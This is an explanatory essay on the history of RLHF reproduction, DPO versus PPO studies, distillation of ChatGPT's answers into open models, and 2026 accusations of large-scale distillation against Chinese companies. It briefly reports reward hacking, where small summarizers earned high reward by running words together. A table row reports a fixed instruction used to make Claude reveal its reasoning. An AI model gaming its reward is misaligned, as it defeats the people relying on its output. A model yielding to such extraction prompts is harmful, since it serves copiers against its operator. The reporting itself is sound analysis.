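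**Padding and position.** Computers process prompts in batches of equal length, so programs fill out the shorter ones with padding tokens. A language model also numbers the positions of its tokens, and padding in front of a prompt should not change the numbers of the real tokens. OpenAI's code corrects for this. Without the correction, the model assigns different probabilities to the same text depending on how much padding it has. In Hugging Face's library, programmers had to supply the corrected numbers when computing probabilities but not when generating text, because the generating function already made the adjustment. When the engineers supplied them for generation too, the generated text collapsed.

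**The end-of-text token.** GPT-2 has no padding token, so programmers commonly use its end-of-text token instead. Fine-tuning ignores padding, so it then also ignores the token that marks the end of an answer, and the model does not learn to stop. Huang and colleagues avoided this by adding a separate padding token.

The end token also matters for the reward. A reward model produces a score at every token, but training only corrects the score at the end. The earlier scores are meaningless. In one example, most of them fell between −4 and −7, while the end token scored 0.65. An answer that reaches the length limit without an end token therefore has no valid score. Huang and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's released summarizer always finished its summaries within the limit. They suspected that OpenAI had given unfinished summaries a fixed score of −1, as the 2019 code did, so they did the same.

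**Reward normalization.** The Bradley–Terry loss leaves the zero point of a reward model arbitrary. If ordinary summaries happen to score around −5, a fixed −1 for failing to finish is a prize. The spread of the scores matters too, because a reward model whose scores vary three times as much makes the same KL penalty only a third as strong in comparison. OpenAI's 2019 code corrects both with a gain $g$ and a bias $b$:

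$$r' = g\,r + b, \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sigma}, \qquad b = -\frac{\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores on answers from the original model. The adjusted scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. OpenAI set only the zero point of the scores for the 2020 summarizer and later for InstructGPT.

**Dropout.** If dropout is on, the model gives slightly different probabilities each time it processes the same text. As a result, the ratio $\rho_t$ isn't exactly 1 before the first update, as it should be, and the estimate of the KL divergence becomes unreliable. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off at every stage.

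**Two versions of Adam.** Adam is the standard procedure for turning gradients, which indicate how each parameter should change, into actual changes. OpenAI had used Google's TensorFlow software, while most later researchers used PyTorch. Both offer Adam with a small safety constant $\varepsilon$ (unrelated to PPO's), but they put it in different places. The two versions divide the step by:

$$\text{TensorFlow: } \sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{PyTorch: } \sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^{\,t}}$$

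$v_t$ is a running average of squared gradients, $t$ counts the steps and $\beta_2$ is usually 0.999. PyTorch's constant is about 1/32 of TensorFlow's at the first step and about 80% of it after a thousand steps. A parameter with tiny gradients can therefore change much more per step in PyTorch at the start of training.

Hugging Face's engineers recorded the answers and rewards from OpenAI's program and trained on them with both TensorFlow's and PyTorch's versions of Adam. After two passes, the largest ratio $\rho_t$ was 1.23 with TensorFlow's version and 1.81 with PyTorch's, and PPO clipped 4.4 times as many tokens with PyTorch's. When they rewrote Adam in PyTorch to follow TensorFlow's formula, the largest ratio fell to 1.25. The difference between the two original versions hardly affected the smallest GPT-2 but caused large jumps in KL divergence in the biggest one. Someone using PyTorch's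 Adam would therefore have trained the model differently even after copying every setting from OpenAI's paper.

Smaller details in the papers could also mislead. For a network of width $d$, the 2020 paper gives the spread of the reward layer's starting weights as $1/(d+1)$, while the code uses $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, which is about 45 times larger at a width of 2,048. Huang and colleagues call this a typo. The paper may just be giving the variance and the code the standard deviation, but a reader without the code could not have been sure.

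### How well did the reproductions work?

For the 2019 tasks of continuing a story cheerfully or descriptively, Hugging Face obtained learning curves nearly identical to those of OpenAI's program. Running the original for comparison was awkward because some of OpenAI's data had been lost or corrupted, and the old software ran only on a particular set of eight graphics chips. Only Amazon rented these out, at about $31 an hour. One training run on the summarization task took almost four days and cost nearly $3,000. The engineers found this task too slow and brittle to include in the reproduction. The reward went up on it, but they had trouble getting the copying behavior that Ziegler and colleagues had reported.

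Huang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the 2020 summarizer. They chose it over InstructGPT partly because summaries are short and easier to judge than answers to arbitrary requests. They started from Pythia, a family of open base models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and ran everything four times with different random seeds. They used one learning rate for all three stages, whereas OpenAI had searched for the best value at each stage.

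The summaries improved with model size, as in OpenAI's paper. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the best 6.9B model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8B and 6.9B models beat the 1.3B summarizer that OpenAI had released, but they are larger, and the judge was a language model, whereas OpenAI had used people. Huang and colleagues don't claim that their 1B model, the closest in size, also beat OpenAI's. In two of the 1B runs, the policy earned high rewards by running words together into long strings, and GPT-3.5 preferred its summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time.

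This reproduction trained its reward models on 92,858 comparisons that OpenAI had released, made by labelers whom Stiennon and colleagues had carefully trained. Because it reused these comparisons, it showed that outsiders could get PPO to work once they had good data, but left open whether they could have collected such data themselves.

Even the released data came with little explanation. Each comparison in the test set has a confidence rating from 1 to 9, and Huang and colleagues were puzzled that their reward model did well on pairs with very low ratings. The 6.9B model was right 79.5% of the time on pairs rated 1, 58.9% on pairs rated 4 and 76.5% on pairs rated 9. They list no pairs rated 5. This pattern suggests that the scale runs from "certainly the first summary" to "certainly the second," with the doubtful cases in the middle. If so, the team misread the ratings, which any of OpenAI's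 labelers could have explained.

### Keeping PPO stable, and the noise in the labels

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, a report from Fudan University and ByteDance, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) wrote that stable RLHF training was still "a puzzle." They said the cost of trial and error with large models discouraged researchers from attempting the reinforcement-learning stage at all, and they complained of a lack of open implementations.

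Zheng and colleagues' main finding was that success depended on constraining how far the policy could move. They recommended watching the length of the answers, the KL divergence and perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is), because these showed whether training was stable better than the reward did. In the failed 1B summarizers, for example, the reward rose while the text deteriorated. They combined the settings that worked into a version called PPO-max and released the code along with their reward models. In their own evaluation, models with 7 and 13 billion parameters trained with PPO-max followed human preferences about as well as ChatGPT.

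The follow-up, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), finds that preference datasets contain wrong and ambiguous choices, and that in most pairs one answer is only slightly better than the other. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), a reward model trained only on the more robust pairs of Anthropic's dataset led to a better policy than one trained on all of them, which supports the concern about noise. Stiennon and colleagues had found the opposite when they dropped labels that their labelers were unsure about. Removing doubtful comparisons therefore helps only if one can identify the right ones, and neither PPO-max nor any other training algorithm does that.

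### DPO: training without reinforcement learning

In May 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University published direct preference optimization (DPO), which avoids most of these difficulties. It trains the language model directly on comparisons, without using a reward model or value model or generating new answers during training.

The derivation starts from the goal that PPO pursues, a high reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. That goal has an exact solution. The best possible policy $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward:

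$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the SFT model, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Solving for the reward gives:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

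The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss, with the policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -E_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

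In the earlier example of two answers about the moon landing, with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is 0.69 before training because the policy equals the reference model and both logarithms are 0. If training makes the preferred rocket answer 55 times as probable as before and the lunar-module answer 3,000 times less probable, the logarithms become about 4 and −8. Their difference multiplied by $\beta$ is 1.2, so the loss is 0.26, the same as for the reward model that scored the answers 1.5 and 0.3.

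Training with this loss is about as simple as supervised fine-tuning, and open projects such as Zephyr quickly adopted it. But the policy learns only from answers collected beforehand. As it changes, the comparisons become less representative of what it writes, and training produces no new answers that would show this. The loss also rewards only the gap in probability between the two answers, and Huang and colleagues saw DPO lower the probability of both the preferred and the rejected summaries. At all three model sizes, the scores implied by the DPO model predicted human choices less accurately than an ordinary reward model did.

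Researchers disagreed about how much performance people lost by skipping PPO. According to *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), experiments in the original DPO paper suggested PPO did worse. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, cites later work in which PPO did better when researchers had tuned it properly. PPO's results therefore depended partly on how well the people running it could tune it.

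### Which part matters most?

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues, including Lambert, changed one part of the process at a time. They worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, and the University of Washington. They started from TÜLU 2, an openly released SFT model with 13 billion parameters, and tested every version on 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and following instructions. The table shows the change in the average score, which was 56.8 for TÜLU 2.

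| Part changed | Comparison | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Best human-labeled set to best set overall, both with DPO | +2.9 (58.1 to 61.0) |
| Algorithm | DPO to PPO, averaged over five datasets | +0.7 |
| Reward model | 13 to 70 billion parameters | +0.6 (62.2 to 62.8) |
| Prompts used during PPO | Extra math and coding prompts mixed in | −0.4 (62.8 to 62.4) |

The choice of data mattered most. Across 14 public datasets, the model's average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Two sets of votes by volunteers on the website Chatbot Arena made the model worse, because its safety score fell sharply. HelpSteer, with 9,270 examples in which labelers rated several qualities separately, did as well as Anthropic's 158,530 comparisons. UltraFeedback, in which an AI model made the judgments, did best.

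PPO beat DPO on all five datasets when both trained on the same comparisons, but by only 0.1 to 1.2 points. PPO did better in reasoning, coding and safety, but worse in truthfulness. A larger reward model helped mainly with grade-school math problems, raising accuracy from 53% to 58%. Accuracy reached 62% when the team also used the math test's training problems as PPO prompts. Changing the prompts did not help for general use.

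Ivison and colleagues summarize their results as gains of up to 8% from better data and up to 2.5% from PPO. Later work repeats this summary, including *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), which concludes that data quality dominates. The two numbers aren't comparable, because the 8% is the gain over a model with no preference training, on the two kinds of benchmark that improved most, while the 2.5% is PPO's advantage over DPO in math. The averages in the table also show that better data helps more than PPO, but by a smaller margin.

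These results also don't show how much OpenAI's private data helped. All 14 datasets were public and none of their answers came from TÜLU 2, so the experiment could not measure the benefit of collecting new comparisons of a model's own answers. The best-performing dataset contained no human preferences.

When the team repeated the training on Llama 3, a newer base model with 8 billion parameters, PPO again scored higher than DPO, 64.9 to 64.1. (One sentence in the paper puts DPO ahead, but the results table puts PPO ahead.) The extra math and coding prompts had done almost no harm on the older model. Although the team had already run PPO dozens of times, it got an unexpected result on Llama 3, where the same prompts and settings cut the average from 65.8 to 58.9.

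### What later studies add

A later controlled comparison suggests that the exact algorithm matters even less. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) used each of 20 DPO variants to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times. None was statistically significantly better than the original DPO, and one, SimPO, was clearly worse. But SimPO ranked first among the methods tested at 7 billion parameters, so a lone researcher ranking algorithms on a small model could easily have picked the wrong one for a large model.

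At 1.5 billion parameters, reinforcement learning on fresh answers beat DPO by 8.9 points on grade-school math, a far larger gap than Ivison and colleagues had found. But the models had trained on the same kind of problem. On harder math and general reasoning tests, all methods scored within about half a point of one another. Li attributes much of the difference to whether a model wrote its answer in the required format. Li never varied the preference data, so the study can't confirm that data matters more than the algorithm.

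It did turn up another silent bug, a fault in how PyTorch shuffled data across several processors. The bug made runs with different random seeds identical, which hid how much results vary by chance. Li thinks it has probably affected other studies.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) qualifies Ivison and colleagues' finding that good judgments about which answer is better matter more than good answers. The trained model got steadily better when researchers kept the rejected answer poor and improved the preferred one, but they saw no consistent trend when they kept the best answer and varied the rejected one. Careful labelers therefore can't make up for a dataset in which even the better answer is weak. *Aligning to What?* (2025) found that switching between DPO datasets barely changed a model's average reward. But DPO didn't raise another model's reward at all in that study, so the training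 may have been too weak to reveal a difference between datasets.

The finding that better reward models have only a weak effect on the policy has held up well. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, a reward model trained on more data scored 79.8 instead of 61.0 on RewardBench, the standard test of reward models, yet produced a slightly worse policy. Zheng and colleagues had written that the reward model's quality sets the upper limit for the policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) found that training with a leading model on that test improved some abilities and damaged others. A newcomer who followed the public rankings could therefore choose the wrong reward model. The reliable check is to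 run the whole training and test the result, which favors teams that can afford many runs.

### When did open code remove the difficulty?

Open code for PPO on language models existed before ChatGPT, in the library TRL, which dates from 2020. Within a few months of ChatGPT's release, CarperAI, an open research group, had adapted this approach for larger models in a library called trlX. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, a tutorial for trlX, recreates the 2020 summarizer on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, again with OpenAI's comparisons. It warns of pitfalls in reward normalization and the KL penalty. Its evidence of success is thin, because it measures how much the summaries' wording overlaps with that of human-written ones and reports no preference rates. Its reward model also uses the end-of-text token as padding, a shortcut that Huang and colleagues later advised against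 because of its effect on fine-tuning.

Code was available earlier, but researchers had no version they could trust until about the spring of 2024, when Huang and colleagues published a program with known results at three model sizes. This was some 16 months after ChatGPT and four years after the paper they were reproducing. By June 2024, Ivison and colleagues were running PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and releasing everything. Everyone else had a workable substitute by then in DPO, which scored less than a point below PPO on average in Ivison and colleagues' tests.

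Most of what had been missing was engineering detail that OpenAI left out of its papers but included in its code. Once someone had found these details, they fitted into a list that others could follow. This makes RLHF different from the lasers Collins studied, which nobody he met had built from written sources alone. The acknowledgments in Huang's two reports name no one at OpenAI. But Huang had co-written a guide to 37 implementation details of PPO in 2022, before he turned to language models. The outsiders who succeeded had years of practice with the algorithm, gained without working at a leading laboratory.

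By 2026 a team could assemble the whole stage from public parts. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, takes its prompts from Anthropic's 2022 dataset and its scores from a downloadable reward model, and collects no new human comparisons. Its developers still had to make choices that aren't built into any library, such as adding a penalty for overlong answers. They also tried a more varied set of prompts, but the reward model could not score the answers reliably, and the model being trained got worse at scientific reasoning and at following instructions.

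## Why did open projects train on ChatGPT's answers, and what did they get?

In early 2023, the quickest way to build an open assistant required neither PPO nor labelers. A developer sent thousands of prompts to one of OpenAI's models and used the answers for supervised fine-tuning of an open base model. This is a form of distillation, training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). A company that distills its own model can also train the student on the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next word, but ChatGPT's users could see only the text.

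The student was usually LLaMA, a family of base models that Meta had released to researchers in February 2023.

### Less than a cent per example

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University set the pattern with *Alpaca*. They started with 175 human-written instructions and their answers. They gave examples from this set to text-davinci-003, a successor to InstructGPT, and had it write and answer similar instructions. This produced 52,000 examples, which they used to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Generating 20 instructions at once cut the cost considerably, according to the project's code page, *Stanford Alpaca*.

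Alpaca's 52,000 training examples cost less than $500, or under one cent each, and the whole model cost less than $600, according to Stanford CRFM (2023), the research center behind the project. If a labeler earning $15 an hour took ten minutes to write an instruction and a good answer, each example would cost $2.50. At that rate, 52,000 examples would cost $130,000 and take about 8,700 hours, not including time to check the work. OpenAI had already paid for the human judgment reflected in Alpaca's data, because its labelers' choices had shaped the model that wrote the answers.

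In a preliminary evaluation, Taori and colleagues found that Alpaca behaved much like text-davinci-003. However, The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem* noted that Alpaca made up more facts. The article also reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, saw such cheap copying as a threat to companies like OpenAI.

The next project, LMSYS's *Vicuna*, got its data for free. University researchers collected about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT, and used them to fine-tune the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The Decoder reported that training cost about $300, half as much as Alpaca for a model almost twice as large. The conversations contained real users' prompts, which OpenAI had also not released. The team claimed that Vicuna reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality, with GPT-4 as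 the judge.

A third group, at the University of California, Berkeley, fine-tuned LLaMA on dialogues gathered from the web. Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) reported in *Koala* that people in a user study often preferred their model to Alpaca and rated it at least equal to ChatGPT in more than half of cases.

### What happened when the Koala team looked closer

The following month, all seven members of the Koala team and one other researcher published a much less hopeful study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). They trained a series of models to imitate ChatGPT and tested what improved as they added more data or used a larger base model. The base models were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, and the training data ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of copied text.

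Their general dataset combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public research collection and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers where people could use ChatGPT bots. They built a second, narrow dataset by showing ChatGPT short factual questions with their answers and having it write 6,000 more question-and-answer pairs. These resembled Natural Questions, a test of facts found on Wikipedia.

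About 70 workers on Mechanical Turk compared the copies with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated roughly 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The ratings soon stopped improving as the researchers added data, but they kept rising with the size of the base model. The researchers also used GPT-4 as a judge, and its ratings followed the same pattern.

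The researchers then tested the models on Natural Questions, on a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions and on programming problems. Training on the general dataset, in any amount they tried, improved none of these results and lowered some. The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions answered correctly. ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Copied data used for fine-tuning | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
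|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

Training on the narrow dataset closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger model and ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying one skill is feasible, but that copying everything ChatGPT could do would take a vast and varied dataset, closer in size to the one used for pretraining. The narrow dataset's 6,000 examples taught the model to answer in a few words, which probably explains some of the improvement, because the test accepts only an exact match. The examples can't have contained the answers to most of the test questions, so they must have mainly helped LLaMA produce facts it had already learned.

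The Mechanical Turk workers had been so impressed because the copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, plain LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time, and the copy trained on the most data did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT itself, when asked again, gave a list 83% of the time. GPT-4 judged 57% of plain LLaMA's answers to have an authoritative tone, compared with 98% of that copy's.

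In one example, the researchers asked how one type of reinforcement-learning algorithm improves on another. ChatGPT and the best copy both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the copy's was completely wrong, but only a reader who knew the subject could tell. The researchers also removed programming questions, which they considered too hard for the workers to assess.

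Gudibande and colleagues argued that open models lagged behind ChatGPT mainly because their base models were weaker, and that open developers should improve those base models instead of collecting more copied answers. Companies that fine-tuned a public base model on private data would be easier to copy than those with a better base model. If two groups had equally good base models, one could imitate the other's assistant without paying for its own labeling.

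If that last claim were true, private human data would be a weak source of advantage. The study could not test it because nobody outside OpenAI had a base model equal to ChatGPT's, so the researchers used model size as a stand-in for quality. They also did not train LLaMA on a comparable set of human-written answers, which might have done no better on the benchmarks. InstructGPT was trained on human data, and after its first RLHF runs it still scored worse than GPT-3 on several public tests. The study therefore shows the limits of fine-tuning on roughly 100,000 answers more clearly than it shows that copied answers are especially weak.

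### Do copied answers teach a model to guess?

Gudibande and colleagues also repeated a warning that fine-tuning on a better model's answers may train the weaker model to make things up. They credited the warning to three people, including John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who helped invent PPO.

Suppose the teacher model always gives the correct year of a minor battle, while the student model can only narrow it to four equally likely years. Across such questions, the student's average loss is lowest, at $-\log(1/4) \approx 1.39$, when it gives each of the four years a probability of 25% and never answers "I don't know." If it gave that answer half the time, each year would get only 12.5% and the loss would rise to $-\log(1/8) \approx 2.08$. Training therefore pushes the student to state a year confidently, although it will be wrong three times out of four.

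Reinforcement learning can correct this, because it scores the student's own answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an admission of ignorance 0. If the student is right with probability $p$, a guess earns on average:

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

With $p$ at 25%, that is −0.5, so the student does better by saying "I don't know". When $p$ is above 50%, it does better by answering. The student can't learn this from the teacher's text, because the teacher hedges on the questions it can't answer itself, which aren't the same ones the student can't answer.

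The Berkeley study's results fit this account but don't establish it. The copies sounded more confident and answered fewer factual questions correctly, but the researchers blamed the drop in accuracy on the mismatch between chatty training data and the test. Natural Questions is also a poor test for guessing, because a wrong answer scores no worse than no answer.

Zorik Gekhman and colleagues at the Technion and Google ran a more direct test in 2024. They fine-tuned a Google model on factual questions and varied how many of the answers were new to it. The model learned new facts more slowly than familiar ones, and as it learned them, it made more mistakes about things it had known before. Stopping the training early avoided most of these added mistakes.

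This supports the warning, at least for short factual questions, though the answers came from a database, not another chatbot. The problem arises whenever the writer of an example knows more than the model, so it also applies to demonstrations written by labelers. OpenAI followed its demonstrations with reinforcement learning, in which labelers' preferences could reward the model for admitting ignorance, but Alpaca and Vicuna were trained only on example answers.

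### Orca and the value of longer answers

Microsoft researchers replied to the Berkeley study within weeks. They agreed that earlier copies had mostly picked up style, and suspected that the answers had been too short and too few. To train their model Orca, also based on LLaMA 13B, they collected about 5 million answers from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4, telling both models to explain their answers step by step. The questions came from an enlarged version of FLAN, a public collection of academic tasks.

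On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca scored more than twice as high as Vicuna and about equaled ChatGPT. It trailed ChatGPT on tests such as law-school and university entrance exams, and was well behind GPT-4. Copying could therefore improve more than style, even with the same base model. But Orca also met the conditions that Gudibande and colleagues had set for success. It had many times more data than their copies, and much of it consisted of academic tasks like those in the benchmarks. The results don't show how much of the gain came from the explanations and how much from the number and choice of questions.

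Stronger evidence came in January 2025 from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that used its own model, R1, as the teacher. R1 was a reasoning model, meaning it wrote out a long chain of thought before answering. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 of R1's outputs, most of which included the reasoning. After this training, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard American mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47.0% when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly instead.

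Qwen was a much better base model than LLaMA was in 2023, so it may have needed less new knowledge and more training in using what it already had. Even so, a student model can learn a good deal from text alone if the text includes the teacher model's reasoning.

Researchers could also train on OpenAI models' answers on a small budget. In 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o1, according to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*. The team used a cheaper OpenAI model to help translate and process them into 10,750 bilingual examples, then trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on those examples.

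### What the student doesn't get

Models trained on ChatGPT's answers reliably learn its format, its tone and what kind of answer people like. They also learn some of its rules. In the Berkeley study, the models became less toxic as the researchers added data, because they learned to decline the same sorts of requests as ChatGPT. Developers could thus get the results of OpenAI's work on refusals without seeing its labeling instructions.

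A project that trains on ChatGPT's answers does not get the human comparisons or the reward model. A published answer does not show which alternatives labelers rejected, or by how much. It also does not show how they would judge the student model's own answers, which have their own typical mistakes. A company that wants its assistant to behave differently from ChatGPT, for example by hedging less, therefore cannot score the change. A student trained only by imitation also inherits the teacher model's errors, and Gudibande and colleagues considered the teacher's ability a rough upper limit on the student's.

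A developer can get past that limit if it has another way to judge answers. It can run code to see whether it works, check math answers against known solutions, or pay people for new comparisons. DeepSeek's researchers concluded from their experiments that distillation was economical, but that surpassing the teacher might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Copying could thus bring a newcomer close to an existing product at little cost, but the newcomer would have to find its own way to improve further.

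### Terms of service

OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic has similar restrictions. These mattered much more to anyone planning to sell a product than to an academic group. The download page for *Koala* limits the model to academic research and makes it subject to both Meta's license for LLaMA and OpenAI's terms. Alpaca and Vicuna were also limited to non-commercial use. Projects such as Dolly and OpenAssistant avoided the restrictions on model outputs by collecting answers from people.

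The restrictions are harder to apply to text that is already public. Gudibande and colleagues pointed out that they had gathered their general dataset without using OpenAI's service, because users had posted the conversations online. Those users had accepted OpenAI's terms, but someone who later downloads their posts may not have. By 2026 developers were also buying logs of conversations from legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), which makes it hard to stop copying by closing accounts.

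Breaking a company's terms is also different from breaking the law. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, notes that distillation is not illegal. The United States and China disagree on whether covert, large-scale copying amounts to intellectual property theft.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

The quality and low cost of DeepSeek's R1 surprised the industry. In late January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek of it, but it did not publish the evidence. During peer review of their R1 paper, which *Nature* published that September, DeepSeek's researchers denied having copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that their base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by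 other AI models.

OpenAI repeated the charge in a letter to a US House committee on February 12, 2026. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work. OpenAI also wrote that Chinese developers had moved from extracting chains of thought to longer processes that included data cleaning and training on preferences.

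Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so it alleged a breach of its regional restrictions as well as its terms. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It based these attributions on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. It also acknowledged that distillation is a common and legitimate method.

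DeepSeek's share was the smallest, but its requests went beyond collecting answers. Some had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so it served as a reward model for reinforcement learning. This supplies part of what ordinary copying lacks, because the teacher model can judge the student's own answers. Others had Claude write out reasoning that might have led to a finished answer.

A copier can become dependent on the model it copies. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

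Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on September 10, gives considerably larger figures. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists seven accused companies: Xiaomi, SenseTime, MiniMax and the four below.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Alleged method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Added a fixed instruction to each request to make Claude reveal its reasoning |
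| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | Passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Diverted requests that users had sent through outside programming tools |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | June and July | Extracted and cleaned up Claude's reasoning through a rotating set of accounts |

The count for Alibaba is nearly 3,000 times the number of examples in Alpaca's dataset. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the reasoning for supervised fine-tuning of three generations of Qwen models. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it did not know whether Moonshot had told customers it was forwarding their questions.

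Two days before Anthropic's report, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a warning titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' model development. They also consider DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data. They advise American companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers to make the stolen data less useful.

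At least one detail in the warning cannot be right as written. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period and about seven months after R1 came out.

The agencies infer the importance of distillation mainly from its scale and sophistication, but the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a model learned from them. Some of the requests attributed to Moonshot and DeepSeek came from customers who wanted an answer, and the companies may not have trained on all of those answers. A proper test would be to train the same base model with and without Claude's answers. DeepSeek ran a similar test when it compared distillation from R1 with reinforcement learning. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion because it competes with these companies and supports limits on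 selling advanced chips to China. It argues that distillation makes those limits look less effective than they are.

Chinese officials rejected the accusations. At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, they told the US Commerce Department that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. People in the Chinese industry told Reuters that better algorithms and model designs had also contributed to their progress.

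Alibaba had not replied to the state-run newspaper *Global Times* when the paper covered an earlier accusation by Anthropic in June. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, a former research director at SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder."

American laboratories have themselves been accused of training on books and articles without permission. Tom's Hardware also cites a *South China Morning Post* report that the American laboratory Thinking Machines used models including Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling.

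## What happened when open projects collected human feedback themselves?

Copying ChatGPT's answers gave open developers no human comparisons, so several groups set out to collect data from people. Some planned to pay vendors, one relied on volunteers and one asked its own employees. Most got useful example answers for supervised fine-tuning, but good comparisons were much harder to get.

### CarperAI's plan for an open InstructGPT

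The first and most ambitious plan came six weeks before ChatGPT. On October 19, 2022, CarperAI, a new laboratory within the open research collective EleutherAI, announced that it would use RLHF to train a large model to follow instructions and then release it. In *Humanloop partners with Stability AI to build the first open-source InstructGPT*, Habib wrote that the model would have 70 billion parameters and that CarperAI would train it from scratch on Stability AI's supercomputer. TechTarget's *AI groups work to tune release large language models* named EleutherAI and the startup Multi as the trainers. Scale AI and Humanloop, a company that adapted models using human feedback, would help collect the comparisons, and Hugging Face would host the finished model.

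In theory, this would have replaced most of what OpenAI did not release. Outsiders would have had the model's weights, and the comparisons could have included that model's own answers. Scale had worked on OpenAI's labeling since 2019.

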